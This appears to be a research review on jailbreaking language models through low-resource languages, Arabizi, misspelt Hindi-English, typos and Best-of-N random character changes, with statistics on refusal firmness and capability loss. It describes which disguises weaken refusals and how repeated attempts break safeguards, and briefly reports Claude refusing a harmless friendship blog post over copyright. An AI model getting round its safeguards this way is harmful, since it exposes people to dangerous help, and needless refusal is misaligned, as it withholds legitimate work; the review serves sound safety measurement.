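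| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 11 / 1 | 15 / 7 |
| GPT-4 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 10 / 6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1 / 0 | 2 / 6 | 5 / 29 | 2 / 33 |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 2 | 12 / 7 | 21 / 45 |
| Vicuna 7B | 57 / 5 | 40 / 8 | 43 / 25 | 29 / 62 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe responses about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but individual languages don't all follow this trend. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 18% of the requests in Thai, a medium-resource language, but only 8% in Swahili, a low-resource one. Its low-resource average depends heavily on Bengali, at 28%, and drops to about 8% without it, below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's low-resource average stays well above its medium-resource average even without Bengali.

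Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, appears safer in low-resource languages because most of its responses in them made no sense. Of those that did, about 75% were unsafe, compared with 60% in English. SeaLLM-v2, built for Southeast Asian languages, shows how much specific training matters. It refused nearly everything in English. In Javanese, one of its target languages, 6% of its responses were unsafe and 12% were invalid. In Swahili, which it wasn't built for, 64% were invalid, and roughly 85% of the rest were unsafe.

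Results for the same model can differ widely between studies. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that AdvBench requests translated into Zulu got past GPT-4's safeguards 53% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Combining several low-resource languages raised the figure to about 79%. Deng and colleagues found an unsafe rate of at most 13% for GPT-4 in any one language, and 27% if a success in any of nine languages counted. Rarity may explain part of the gap, since Zulu makes up about 0.001% of Common Crawl and Swahili almost 0.01% (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*). The studies also used different requests and judged the responses differently.

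In Zulu, GPT-4 refused only 17% of the requests. The remaining 30% of its responses were unclear. With low-resource languages, it often just named the language or translated the request into English. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how often models gave harmful answers separately from how often they followed the request. It describes two "curses" of low-resource languages: answers are more often harmful, which helps an attacker, but less often relevant, which makes them less useful to the attacker.

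Models that refuse weakly in any language could inflate such results, but probably not by much. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested AdvBench questions in 74 languages, reports that all four models refused every question in English. Any harmful answer in another language was therefore to a question that the same model refused in English.

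If missing examples in other languages are the cause, adding them should help. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, about 30% of which dealt with unsafe requests. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Shen and colleagues tried alignment training in one language and in several, but neither curse disappeared. The two results are compatible because examples of refusals can teach a model to refuse more but can't give it a good command of a language it barely saw in pretraining.

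### Translating the whole attack

The Tamil test translated most of each jailbreak, including the instructions around the request, which probably made the prompts harder to understand. When Deng and colleagues added a popular persona prompt in English to their translated requests, ChatGPT's unsafe rate averaged 80.9% across the nine languages. When they translated the persona as well, the rate fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instructions. Llama 2 and Tamil-Llama may have resisted the Tamil versions of Pliny and CodeJB for a similar reason.

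Marx and Dunaiski tested seven somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Single translated requests rarely worked, and their success rate exceeded 10% only on DeepSeek-V3, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They contrast these results with the 83.5% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili, and conclude that translation alone has become less effective. But the 83.5% included the English persona. The rate without it was 7.9%, so plain Swahili requests rarely worked in 2023 either.

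They also replayed conversations in which people had gradually talked a model into a harmful answer. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages, and the researchers kept the 55 conversations that survived translation best. Native speakers then took over some of the same conversations, improving the translation and adapting to the model's replies. These are the average success rates:

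| Language | Fixed conversations | Live testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% |
| Zulu | 49% | 62% |
| Xhosa | 46% | 58% |

In the fixed conversations, English was more effective than any other language tested. Nonsensical and irrelevant replies were more common in Zulu and Xhosa, so the attacker seems to have lost more from the model's poorer understanding of the translations than they gained from weaker refusals. The comparison also favored English because the conversations came from a collection of successful jailbreaks.

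Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages, and better translations were strongly associated with higher success. But their comparison with live testers is poor evidence for this conclusion. With live testers, success rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, and by only 12 or 13 points in Xhosa and Zulu. The whole improvement could have come from testers adapting to the model's replies. The live testers also used only three of the seven models.

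### Arabic written with digits

Many Arabic speakers type messages in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks. In this style, called Arabizi, "3yn" is "eye" and "7lw" is "sweet". Arabizi looks like leetspeak, but its "3" stands for a consonant that has no Latin letter, while a leetspeak "3" stands for the letter "e".

Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, sent all 520 AdvBench requests to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in several forms and read the responses themselves. One form replaced Arabizi's digits with ordinary letters. Another was the formal transliteration that language learners use, which has accented letters instead of digits. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that the model misunderstood, then the percentage that it answered unsafely.

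| Form | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| English leetspeak | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Arabic script | 2.3 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| Arabizi with digits | 61.0 / 3.5 | 52.1 / 1.9 |
| Arabizi without digits | 46.3 / 10.2 | 32.9 / 4.6 |
| Accented transliteration | 28.7 / 12.1 | 7.1 / 2.9 |

English leetspeak was as weak here as in earlier tests. Arabizi with digits looks equally weak on GPT-4, with the same 3.5%, but this is because GPT-4 failed to understand most of the Arabizi requests, whereas it usually refused the leetspeak ones. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave instructions for an Egyptian dessert called "the bomb".

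Excluding misunderstandings and responses that only translated the request, 2.6% of GPT-4's responses were unsafe in Arabic script, 17% in Arabizi with digits and about 25% in each of the other two forms. So writing Arabic in Latin letters weakened GPT-4's refusals considerably, but the digits hid much of the effect by making the requests hard to read.

Odd spelling is harder to read in a language or script the model has seen little of, because context helps less. Digit substitutions that GPT-4 can read with little difficulty in English can therefore make a sentence in romanised Arabic unreadable. The researchers' version may also have been harder to read than real Arabizi, because they converted Arabic letter by letter. Arabic script usually omits short vowels, so *qalam* ("pen") became "8lm", whereas people typing Arabizi often include those vowels.

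When Al Ghanim and colleagues told GPT-4 to convert transliterated prompts to standard Arabic and translate them into English before answering, unsafe answers fell from 12.1% to 0.8% and misunderstandings fell from 28.7% to 15.6%. This suggests that GPT-4 had given some of the unsafe answers because it understood the prompt well enough to answer but not well enough to refuse.

Refusals can also be misleading. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated requests cited copyright, which had nothing to do with the requests. Claude also cited copyright when refusing to write a blog post about friendship and love.

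### Hindi spelled by ear

Romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, though unlike leetspeak it has no digits to decode. *"Hinglish" Language* (2019), a study of the mixture of Hindi and English common on social media, lists "pyaar", "pyar" and "pyr" as spellings of the word for love. People who write this way often spell English words by sound too, so "design" might become "dezain".

Aswal and Jaiswal tested whether these spellings get past refusals. They rewrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios in English, then mixed in Hindi, then misspelled the sensitive words phonetically. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was relevant. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of non-refusals that were relevant.

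| Model | English | Hindi-English | Hindi-English, misspelt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% / 100% | 24% / 99% | 50% / 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% / 99% | 34% / 98% | 63% / 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% / 98% | 65% / 89% | 55% / 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% / 99% | 74% / 94% | 68% / 74% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 still understood the misspelt prompts, and misspelling roughly doubled the success rate on both. Gemma and Mistral understood them less well, and their success rates fell. Mistral rarely refused undisguised prompts in English, so disguising them could do little to reduce refusals.

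On GPT-4o mini, the misspelt prompts worked 50% of the time by themselves but between 0% and 18% of the time when combined with one of four jailbreak templates. A familiar persona can evidently make a model more likely to refuse a disguised request. GPT-4o may therefore have refused Albert in the Tamil test because of its persona, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of typos.

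Aswal and Jaiswal attribute the vulnerability to the tokenizer, which splits a misspelt sensitive word into harmless-looking fragments. In the examples they analysed, these fragments contributed much less to a refusal than the correctly spelled word. However, they chose examples where misspelling had worked, and their other evidence suggests a cause beyond the tokenizer. They trained simple classifiers on Llama 3's internal activity to separate harmful English prompts from harmless ones. On misspelt prompts, the classifiers worked almost as well in layers 7 to 17 of the model's 32, but no better than chance in the last layers. The model had apparently recombined the fragments and detected that the prompt was harmful, then lost that information before it answered.

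The researchers then retrained only the layers after the 17th, so that misspelt prompts would produce the same outputs as their English versions. On a separate set of automatically generated prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 22%, and the responses stayed relevant. The rate fell without any change to the tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't be the whole cause.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a much larger benchmark, seems to show the opposite effect, but on harmless tasks. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Tamil, with 45,216 prompts. Average "jailbreak success" fell from 75.5% in native scripts to 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two. The tasks behind these figures were passages from Wikipedia, wrapped in instructions typical of jailbreaks. The models had to reply in a set format with a decision to comply, refuse or abstain, and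 the benchmark counted a malformed reply as abstaining. A model that couldn't read romanised Tamil, or garbled the format, would therefore look more resistant.

The drop also varied widely, from 64 percentage points on Gemma 2 9B to 9 on GPT-4o and almost nothing on Qwen 1.5 7B. When the researchers removed the required format, success was close to 100% on nearly every model, as it should be for harmless tasks. The benchmark also includes openly harmful requests. The test without a required format had 60 of these, five per language, and the models failed to refuse 12% to 21% of them. The researchers don't report how romanisation changed that rate.

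## Typos and repeated attempts, 2024–2026

Ordinary English typos are even easier to read than phonetically misspelt Hindi-English, and a single misspelt prompt usually helps an attacker little. But each new set of typos gives the attacker another try at a request the model normally refuses, and only one try has to succeed.

### How a typo can change an answer

A typo often changes how a word is split into tokens but usually leaves its meaning clear. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) isolated the effect of the split by dividing correctly spelled text into unfamiliar tokens. Across 20 benchmarks, chat models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance when the splits were random and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The models treated the text as if it contained misspellings. Models without post-training reproduced these apparent misspellings and their output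 became nonsense, while chat models still answered fluently.

Real typos change the letters as well, and strong models cope with those too. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports in its review of earlier work that GPT-4 was nearly as resistant to misspellings as human readers.

A few typos therefore barely affect the model's understanding, so if they change the response, it must be mainly by changing the chance of refusal. That chance is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because a chat model draws each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Slightly different input tokens can change whether the model refuses when refusing and complying are almost equally likely, but they make little difference when it is nearly certain to refuse.

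*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models' responses vary like this when requests contain no typos. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting points for the random draws). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature 0 alone, 5% to 12% did, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these differences were the judge's errors, including at least 9 of the 81 on Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0.

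Responses varied much more on some topics than on others. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this definition, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall figures therefore overstate how often these models respond inconsistently to dangerous requests.

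A high refusal rate didn't guarantee consistency, either. Qwen 3 8B refused most often (92.5% of responses), but 27.7% of the requests it received got mixed labels. Gemma 3 12B refused least often (78.5%) and had the fewest mixed labels (18.4%).

In Larsen's data, requests with obviously harmful words got slightly more consistent labels, but the correlation was weak (0.18), and he presents it only as a lead for further study. A typo in such a word could weaken the cue, much as Aswal and Jaiswal found for misspelt Hindi-English words.

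### One misspelt prompt at a time

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest measurement of misspelling by itself. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics, each rewritten in 20 ways, including misspelling. Eight models answered every version at temperature 0.7. The table gives the percentage of requests each model fulfilled, with two other rewritings for comparison.

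| Model | Plain | Misspelt | Technical terms | Caesar cipher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 35 | 49 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 16 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 30 | 32 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 36 | 45 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | 33 | 48 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 69 | 83 | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | 69 | 76 | 1 |

Misspelling raised the average by only about three percentage points. With 440 requests, chance could produce a difference of roughly six points on one model, so only Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B clearly became more compliant. The effect was not consistently linked to capability. It was larger on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but smaller on Llama 3 70B than on Llama 3 8B.

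The Caesar cipher had a much bigger effect, but it mostly increased refusals, because every model except GPT-4o produced nonsense, which counted as refusal. Technical vocabulary helped the attacker more than typos did on every model, even though it disguises nothing.

The rates for plain requests are high partly because SORRY-Bench includes topics on which developers disagree. Most models in the wider benchmark freely gave legal advice, for example, but fulfilled only about a tenth of requests for harassment. The style of the requests also made little difference to a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), it complied with 16.1% of the SORRY-Bench requests written as role play and 21.8% of those in slang, compared with 34.7% of those in Tamil.

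Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, reports far higher rates. He tested seven open models with invisible characters, look-alike letters, encodings and "structural" changes. The structural changes, which reorder characters or break words apart, are the closest to typos. Their success rates ranged from 32% on gpt-oss 20B to 86% on the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1. Size didn't predict resistance. Averaged over all four kinds of change, the success rate was 78.0% on the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, 40.0% on the 8B, 78.5% on the 14B and 64.0% on the 32B.

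It is hard to tell from these figures what the character changes did, because Sarabamoun gives no success rate for the plain prompts. A version of Mistral 7B fulfilled 67% of the plain requests in SORRY-Bench, so the 84% he reports for structural changes on Mistral 7B might reflect only a modest effect. He also used just ten base prompts and relied mainly on keyword rules to judge the responses. The most resistant model, gpt-oss 20B, almost entirely withstood invisible characters (4%) and look-alikes (10%) but was weaker against structural changes. A program can strip out or standardise unusual characters, but to undo a typo it has to work out which word the writer meant.

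### Many random changes

If one misspelt version rarely works, an attacker can try several. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 random variants of each request by editing, inserting or deleting about 5% of its characters, or by adding a random string. They used temperature 0, where an unchanged prompt gets essentially the same answer each time, so any gain had to come from the changes. The success rate rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. Changes inside the request worked much better than added strings, and larger models tended to be safer. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B complied after a single character was changed.

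Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took the idea much further with a program that scrambles letters, capitalises at random and replaces some characters. It might turn "how do I bake bread" into "hOw dO I bkae BRead". The program sends the result to the model, has a judge check the answer, and repeats until an answer is harmful or the attempts run out. Each attempt uses new random changes that don't depend on earlier results. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, excluding those about copyright, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request at temperature 1. People reviewed every answer that the judge flagged, although an incomplete answer could still count as a success.

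The table shows the share of requests with at least one success. The last column is for resending the plain request, and its figures are calculated from the improvements the study reports.

| Model | Changed, 100 attempts | Changed, 500 attempts | Changed, 10,000 attempts | Plain, 500 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 68% | 89% | about 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 56% | 78% | about 2.5% |
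| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 24% | about 50% | about 7% |

(The study's text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude at 500 attempts. The table swaps them, because a curve of the type that Hughes and colleagues fitted, drawn through each model's other two results, predicts about 69% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude.)

Most of the success therefore came from the changes rather than from resampling, especially on Claude. Turning off the model's own randomness by setting the temperature to 0 lowered the success rate after 10,000 attempts by less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

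Few of the successful prompts worked reliably. When Hughes and colleagues resent each one 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful answers 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If success had been pure luck, a prompt found after hundreds of failures would almost never have worked again. The changes in these prompts seem to make compliance considerably more likely, but the result still depends on random sampling.

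*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers more direct evidence that the change itself matters. Biroli examined the internal state of Qwen 2.5 3B at the end of each altered prompt, before the model had written anything. Using that state, a linear predictor explained 69% of the variation in how often different alterations of the same request succeeded. Most of the alterations were random noise added to the model's numerical representation of the text, but a smaller test with character changes gave similar results.

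Nobody has identified what makes a set of typos effective. Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. With early toxicity classifiers, an attacker could compile a dictionary of useful misspellings. The number of attempts a request needed was more predictable, since requests that needed many on one model usually needed many on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

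### The mathematics of refusal firmness

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds, so that a lower p means a firmer refusal. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N if they are independent, which makes the chance of at least one success

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here is the result for three requests:

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
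| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 25.2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63.4% | 9.5% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63.2% | 87.7% |

A model that looks fairly safe when tested with one attempt per request looks very unsafe with 100. A 99% refusal rate is adequate for ordinary conversation but not against a program that can keep repeating a request.

The later figures depend on how p varies between requests, as well as on its average. If all three requests had p = 0.037, the average would still be 3.7% at one attempt, but at 100 attempts it would be 97.7% instead of 57.6%. For any given average, a set of requests with different values of p always breaks more slowly than one with equal values, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that have already broken.

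In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the random character changes on three undefended open models, using 100 HarmBench requests with 100 attempts each. The last column shows what the formula would give if every request had the average p.

| Model | Success per attempt | Requests broken in 100 attempts | Expected with equal p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.32% | 89% | over 99.9% |
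| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.28% | 62% | 98.7% |

Gemma still refused 38 requests after repeated attempts. If p were the same for every request, it would have refused only one or two. The model refuses some requests far more firmly than others, which its average doesn't show.

The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. In an early version of another test, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt to a model a hundred times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, which amounted to repeating one attempt. They recommend counting how many responses differ.

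### Where the power law comes from

When Hughes and colleagues plotted success against the number of attempts, they found that most models roughly followed

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law. Once the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that remain unbroken. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half.

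The result is puzzling because the formula for a single request predicts a much faster fall. For small p, (1 − p)^N is about e^(−pN), which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and confirmed that each request follows the exponential curve, and that the power law appears only in the average over requests.

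The reason is the spread of p. After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken the requests with p well above 1/N and very few of those with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. Suppose that the density of requests near p = 0 is C × p^(b − 1), where C is a constant. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/N gives

unbroken share ≈ (C / b) × N^(−b)

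which is a power law with the same b. (In the exact version, the gamma function Γ(b) replaces 1/b.) Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this kind of spread produces a power law and, under mild conditions, that a power law requires it. Each request breaks exponentially fast once its turn comes, but there are always some with a much smaller p still waiting.

On Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate rose faster than the power law predicts. It succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so there were no requests with a very low chance of success per attempt to slow the rise in the average.

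Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to 100 attempts per request and use it to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points across three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. Putting each request's observed success rate directly into the formula gave an error of 12.04 points, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts then has a predicted success rate of zero.

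Biroli disputes the power law itself. In his data, b kept growing, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. He models the spread of p with a distribution in which extremely firm refusals are rarer than a power law requires. Using data from up to 100 attempts, he predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. The beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is good evidence against a fixed b on those models, but he tested no commercial ones. The difference matters much more for claims about what an attacker could do with a million attempts than for modest extrapolations, where it has little effect.

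No curve can show that every request will eventually break, though Hughes and colleagues suggest this may happen. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero for some request, repetition never helps, and a test with a limited number of attempts can't distinguish zero from a very small p.

### Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts

A published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first attack could choose the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second got a single answer. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the first method was better.

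Repeating the plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 mostly mild prompts from another comparison, 50 attempts at a very high temperature succeeded on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had succeeded on 88% with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge. A study that claims a disguise works should therefore give the plain request as many attempts as the disguised one.

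The ranking of two attacks can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random typos with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. The typos were less successful with one attempt but had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 92.6% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The one-attempt ranking is more relevant to a casual user, and the 1,000-attempt ranking to someone who can script unlimited requests.

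Small tests also leave wide margins of error, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies how this affects rare successes. If a model refuses a request 100 times in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

A judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success on 63% of requests, even for a model that never complies. In Biroli's experiments, two automatic judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same answers as unsafe. People who checked a sample from Qwen 2.5 3B agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Reviewing the flagged answers by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, removes most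 of these false successes.

The average success rate of single attempts sets an upper limit on the share of requests that repeated attempts would break, but with enough attempts that limit is too close to 100% to be informative. At the 0.04% success rate of fixed obfuscations on Fable 5, 10,000 independent attempts per request would break at most about 98% of requests. A useful estimate would need the success rate for each request.

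## How much ability survives a disguise, 2024–2026

Some of the harmful answers counted in an attack success rate are useless. Yong and colleagues, who had tested Zulu on GPT-4, also reported that requests translated into Scots Gaelic got past its safeguards 43% of the time, and they printed the start of one answer as an example. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 the request from that example three times and read the full answers. All three advised making a plan, collecting materials, putting them together and testing the result, which would suit almost any project.

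### Willing but unhelpful

To separate useful answers from empty ones, Souly and colleagues wrote a test called StrongREJECT. It has 313 requests that the major developers all prohibit, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour and a grader can tell whether the model has done so. A language model reads each response and scores it as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

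where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model complies but its answer rates only 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the score is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38.

Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT, their own method, overrated them by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks (correlation −0.39). When the researchers graded 37 jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o.

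A low score can mean that the model refused or that it answered badly. Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments to rule out refusal. In one, they sent the jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model trained to undo its safety training. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that had best overcome refusals on other models tended to produce the worst answers. The researchers noticed this decline in quality especially in prompts with unusual encodings.

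Part of this trade-off may be an artefact. The study measured how well each jailbreak overcame refusals by using phrase matching, the grader that had done worst in its own comparison. Phrase matching counts a nonsensical reply to an unreadable disguise as willing, and the same disguise would also get poor answers out of Dolphin. The experiments are therefore good evidence that jailbreaks can reduce a model's ability, but weaker evidence that the attacks which defeat refusal best reduce it the most.

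### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked correctness without assessing harmful answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

"The Jailbreak Tax" used a system prompt or extra training to teach Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it relied on the model's existing refusals and reworded arithmetic problems to sound dangerous, so "1 + 1" might become "1 bomb + 1 bomb". Because strange wording could itself cause mistakes, it kept only the problems that the model could solve in an equally strange but innocent version, about unicorns or magic potions.

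The jailbreak tax is then

(B − J) / B

where B is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse and J is its accuracy on the questions that it answers when jailbroken. If a model normally solves 90% of a set of problems, but only 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is a third. Leaving refusals out of J keeps the tax separate from the success rate. It measures roughly the last term in the earlier formula for a successful attack, the chance that an answer is useful once the model has complied.

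Across eight attacks, the tax, or share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, reduced it the most, removing up to 91% of a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes.

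Oddly, PAIR was also one of the best attacks in the StrongREJECT tests. Its answers may have been convincing but wrong, which StrongREJECT's ratings could miss. Or the rewriting may have damaged the question, since altering one number can change a word problem's answer, while a request for general advice can still be clear after a loose paraphrase. Some later graders also check correctness. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares each response with a reference answer and labels it as a refusal, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful.

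Nikolić and colleagues expected that more capable models might lose less accuracy, but Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much as the 8B and 70B versions. None of their eight attacks used leetspeak, typos, ciphers or code. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which made the 70B model lose more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems. A larger model can't recover information that is lost when an attack rewrites a question, but a cipher keeps the whole question, so a model that is better at reading it should lose less accuracy.

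### Reading a cipher and reasoning in it

A cipher can reduce ability in two ways. The model may misread the question, or it may read it correctly and then have to think or write in an unfamiliar code. Guo, Sleight and Roger studied the second problem in *All Code, No Thought* (2025). According to the summary in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they found that models that could translate a cipher accurately still reasoned poorly when they had to write out their reasoning in it. Translating a cipher and reasoning in it seem to be different skills, so a translation test is weak evidence of how well a model can reason in the cipher.

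Even a strong model can lose much of its accuracy under a disguise. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, under two attacks that scattered the question across a longer text and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, relative losses of 34% and 56%. Each question has four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

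### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a much wider range of disguises on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 were ciphers, including leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code. Most came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards for a reward or as professional testers, and the rest came from published research.

The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. GPQA Diamond covers several sciences, and the other four cover biology, from recalling facts to planning how to clone DNA. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, such as telling the model to decode everything first, and kept the best result, because an attacker would also try several. They did the same for the undisguised questions.

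Each cell in the table shows the share of its accuracy that a model loses, on average, under the jailbreaks. The last column averages the five benchmarks.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | VCT | ProtocolQA | CloningScenarios | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 30.2% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 26.8% | 13.7% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 29.7% | 24.3% |
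| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.7% | 10.0% | 20.7% | 11.3% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 17.8% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 5.8% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.5% | 5.9% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 5.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 24.5% | 7.7% |

Each loss is the share of its plain accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of 39.5% (1 − 39.1/64.6). Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a loss of 5.5%.

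The real gap is probably wider, because guessing props up the weaker model's score. Subtracting 25 points from each of these accuracies raises the losses to about 64% for Haiku and 8% for Opus. (This overcorrects a little, since a response with no usable answer scores zero and not 25%.)

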